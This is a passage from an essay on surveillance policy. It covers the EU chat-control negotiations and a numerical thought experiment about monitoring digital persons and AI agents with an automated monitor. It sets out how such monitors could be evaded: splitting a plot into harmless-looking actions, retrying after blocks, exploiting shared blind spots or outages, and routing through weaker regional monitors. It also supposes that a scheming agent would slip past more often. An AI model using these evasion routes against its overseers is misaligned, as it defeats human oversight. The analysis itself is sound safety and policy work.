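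Negotiators have spent 2026 working on a permanent law. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the main dispute as whether services may scan all users voluntarily or must scan those under suspicion. This resembles the choice between inspecting every encrypted home and inspecting only those where there is specific evidence against the occupant. At least nine member states want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and particular users, and to require a judge's approval.

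Reuter reports that the negotiators are now also discussing combining voluntary scanning of everyone with broader orders to scan. A representative of Digitale Gesellschaft calls this a ridiculous compromise because it adds targeted searches to mass surveillance instead of replacing it. Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning.

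### Encrypted services

The hardest part of the dispute has been end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The Commission's original proposal, in May 2022, also covered encrypted messages. Services would have checked them by client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone examines a message before encrypting it.

In 2021 a group of security researchers argued that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. One of them, the engineer Ross Anderson, wrote a paper against the proposals in 2022. He doubted that software could recognise grooming in text well enough, and argued that preventing violence against children depends on local police officers, social workers and teachers, whom AI can't replace. The Parliament rejected scanning encrypted messages, and the member states eventually did too.

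The current exemption explicitly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, and by June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude them from the permanent law too. That agreement now looks less secure. Reuter reports a warning from the German bar association that Ireland, which currently chairs the member states' negotiations, has proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association thinks this could make client-side scanning possible. The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026. If it fails, the exemption still runs until April 2028.

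If the law keeps excluding encrypted services, anyone who knows that companies scan messages can switch to an app that can't be scanned. The people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to switch, much as Iraq did its weapons work where inspectors weren't looking. Scanning messages on every phone would make this harder, but it would also put a monitor in every private conversation and give enormous power to whoever updates the software.

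### Ten billion digital persons

Suppose ten billion digital persons live in encrypted homes, and a monitor reviews each action as it leaves a home. Each person takes 1,000 such actions a day, and each year one person in a billion attempts a catastrophe. The monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of the attempts, the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode in March 2026.

Only the two error rates here are real. They come from tests on well-meaning programming agents, and an agent that plotted carefully would probably evade the monitor more often than those agents did.

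With these numbers, each person suffers four wrongful blocks a day. There are ten attempts a year, and 1.7 get through. In general, if N is the population, a the share who attempt a catastrophe each year and m the miss rate, the number that get through is

N × a × m.

The cost per person doesn't depend on N. If each review costs a hundredth of a cent, monitoring one person costs 10 cents a day, or $36.50 a year, whether the population is ten billion or ten trillion. The total cost grows with N, but so does the number of people paying it. Wrongful blocks also stay at four per person, so the number of missed catastrophes is the only one of these problems that gets worse as N grows.

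| Population | Attempts per year | Missed per year at 17% | Miss rate needed for one a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion | 10 | 1.7 | 0.1% |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 170 | 0.001% |
| 10 trillion | 10,000 | 1,700 | 0.0001% |

So even if a society could easily afford its monitor at every size, it might be reasonably safe at one size and almost certain to suffer a disaster at another. To stay equally safe as its population grows a thousandfold, it has to cut the monitor's miss rate a thousandfold. No monitor of AI agents has come close to the figures in the last column, and measuring a miss rate of one in a million would take millions of realistic tests.

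How much this matters depends on how far a catastrophe spreads. If each one kills a million people, 1,700 catastrophes a year among ten trillion people and 1.7 among ten billion both give each person about a 0.017% annual risk of death. Ordinary crime works this way, which is why a large country isn't automatically more dangerous to live in than a small one. But if a single successful attempt can kill everyone, the larger population is in far more danger. Even a population of ten billion has only a 16% chance of surviving a year with ten attempts, each with an independent 17% chance of success.

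One remedy is therefore to limit how far the damage can spread. If ten trillion people lived in 1,000 groups that couldn't destroy one another, each group would face the same risk as a population of ten billion. That is still 1.7 a year in this example, so the groups would also have to be much smaller or the monitor much better.

The result also depends heavily on how many chances the monitor gets. Suppose an attempt takes five separate actions, and the monitor has an independent 17% chance of missing each one. The chance of missing all five is about 0.014%, so even a population of ten trillion would have only about 1.4 missed catastrophes a year. But if plotters could make each action look as harmless as Ana and Ben did by splitting their scheme, about 90% of attempts would succeed, or about 9,000 a year.

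### Reviewing only dangerous physical actions

Most of what people do couldn't cause a catastrophe, so a monitor could ignore speech, ordinary purchases and paid work on a computer, and review only actions such as commands to DNA synthesisers and orders for dangerous chemicals. Suppose each person takes one such action a day, and the population is again ten billion.

| What the monitor reviews | Wrongful blocks per person | Missed attempts per year |
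| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 actions a day | 4 a day | 1.7 |
| One dangerous physical action a day | 1.5 a year | 1.7 |
| The same, if 10% of attempts need no such action | 1.5 a year | 2.5 |
| The same, with a monitor that misses only 1% | 1.5 a year | 1.1 |

The narrower review is almost a thousand times less annoying and, if the list of dangerous actions is complete, no less safe. If the list is incomplete, a better monitor helps little. In the last row, 1.0 of the 1.1 missed attempts never reach the monitor. It would then be more useful to look for what the list leaves out, such as a plot that works entirely through computers or by persuading people.

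Narrowing the review also changes what the overseer can do after a block. When the monitor reviews everything, it raises about 15 trillion false alarms a year and catches about eight real plots. A blocked person is almost certainly innocent, so the overseer can do little more than let them try again. That lets plotters try again too. A plotter with a 17% chance of success on each try has about an 84% chance of succeeding within ten tries. Ten blocks would attract no attention, because an innocent person is blocked 1,460 times a year.

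If the monitor reviews only dangerous physical actions, it raises about 15 billion false alarms a year. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 1.2 million full-time human or digital reviewers, or one for every 8,200 people. Reviewing every block under the broader system would take 1.2 billion reviewers, or 12% of the population. Under the narrower system, an action can therefore stay blocked until someone has reviewed it, which stops a plotter from simply retrying. The reviewers will also make mistakes, and they may get as tired of harmless requests as Claude Code's users did.

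The savings could also pay for better reviews. If society is willing to spend $36.50 per person per year, or 10 cents a day, it can spend a hundredth of a cent on each of 1,000 daily actions or all 10 cents on one. Ten cents would buy a review by a much stronger model, or by several models that check each other. I think this is the best argument for the narrower review, although it wouldn't help the victims of harm inside a mind, who can't be detected by either version.

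### Minds too fast for a human appeal

So far we have assumed that the digital persons live at human speed. If they think and act a thousand times faster, each still suffers four wrongful blocks in what feels like a day, which is 4,000 per calendar day.

A digital person who thinks a block is wrong should be able to appeal it. If a human takes ten minutes to decide, the wait feels like a week to the digital person, and a week in a human court would feel like 19 years. They could pause themselves until the decision came, but their friends, rivals and customers would carry on without them.

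The obvious solution is to use faster judges, which would have to be AI systems or other digital persons. Humans could then check a sample of their decisions, as engineers re-checked the work of pollution auditors in Gujarat. But if the judges developed a bias, they could apply it for years, as the defendants experience time, before a human noticed.

Physical actions are again the easiest to review. If a DNA synthesiser takes hours to run, ten minutes of human review adds little to the total time, even if the wait feels long to the person who ordered the job. Human review is much less practical for trade or conversation between fast minds, because delaying each action by ten minutes would bring most activity to a halt.

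Speed also increases the danger in the same way population does. If one person in a billion attempts a catastrophe in each year they experience, ten billion people at a thousand times human speed make 10,000 attempts per calendar year. The monitor misses 1,700 of them, the same number it would miss among ten trillion people at human speed. An overseer who counted only the population could underestimate the number of attempts by a factor of a thousand.

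People would also respond slowly. Even if they repaired a gap in the monitor within an hour, as Lean's developers did with their kernel bug, plotters running at a thousand times human speed would have the equivalent of about six weeks to use it.

### One monitor for everybody

A single monitor is cheaper to build, test and improve than many. It also makes all of society depend on the same mistakes.

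In the earlier example of ten attempts in a year, the monitor has a 16% chance of stopping all ten if its misses are independent. If the attempts always succeed or fail together, it stops all ten in 83% of years and none in the other 17%. An average of 1.7 attempts a year get through in both cases, but if one success is enough to destroy civilisation, the second case is much safer in any single year.

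I don't take much comfort from this, because plotters can learn. A gap in the monitor stays open until somebody finds and closes it. One person who discovers it can tell others, or make a thousand copies of themselves who also know it. If everyone faces the same monitor, a method that works once will probably work everywhere.

False alarms can also come all at once. If a bad update makes an otherwise perfect monitor block every action for a day and a half each year, it has the same false-alarm rate as a monitor that wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions at random. The random blocks would be a nuisance, but during the outage nobody could buy electricity, send a repair robot or call an ambulance. If the operators responded by letting every action through, a plotter could get past the monitor by causing an outage.

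Requiring approval from two separate monitors would reduce the number of missed attempts. If their errors were independent, only 2.9% of attempts would get past both, and the expected number of successes would fall from 1.7 to about 0.3 a year. But each person would face almost eight wrongful blocks a day instead of four. In practice the two monitors would share some blind spots, as auto mode and the human testers did, so the gain would be smaller.

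Each region could also have a different monitor, so that a bad update affects only part of the population. This protects well against outages but rather poorly against catastrophes, because a plotter could send a command through the region with the weakest monitor. If the resulting disease spread everywhere, the stronger monitors elsewhere would not have helped.

The 100 citizens on Bostrom's panel would probably make different mistakes from the software. But they would see only the clips that the software had flagged, so they could correct its false alarms but not its misses. To find the misses, they would also need to see some clips that the software had passed.

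### Who sets the monitor's rules

Whoever decides what the monitor blocks can change what everyone is able to do without sentencing anyone or sending police. Bostrom accepts that universal surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might also be no other country left to show that a better way existed.

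He considers building the system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off until an emergency. This might prevent a rushed and more dangerous version later, but it also creates what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", where the system already exists and a bad government only has to turn it on. To guard against this, he suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information they need. He leaves open how well these safeguards would work.

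The EU's experience partly supports both sides. A temporary exemption became a longer one, and the member states and the Commission now want to make it permanent. Many governments also want to extend the searches to new images and grooming. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes critics who say that the member states' draft rewards or penalises services depending on whether they scan, which would make the scanning less voluntary than it sounds. But the Parliament has resisted mass scanning for years, and the EU never adopted the 2022 plan for encrypted messages. The need for several institutions to agree has slowed the expansion but hasn't ruled it out.

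Keeping the list of forbidden actions short helps. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to stop actions that a very large majority condemns, such as destroying a city. That is a fairly strong limit in a human population, but a faction of digital persons could copy itself until it became the majority. The law would then need another test, such as approval by bodies whose membership doesn't depend on the number of copies.

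A short list also makes abuse easier to notice. Suppose the people who run the monitor secretly make it block one extra payment a day for each of a million supporters of an opposition party. If the monitor reviews everything, this adds a million blocks to the usual 40 billion a day, and each victim sees five instead of four. They might never realise that anyone had singled them out. If the monitor reviews only dangerous physical actions, its operators would first have to add payments to the list, and the victims would go from one or two blocks a year to one every day.
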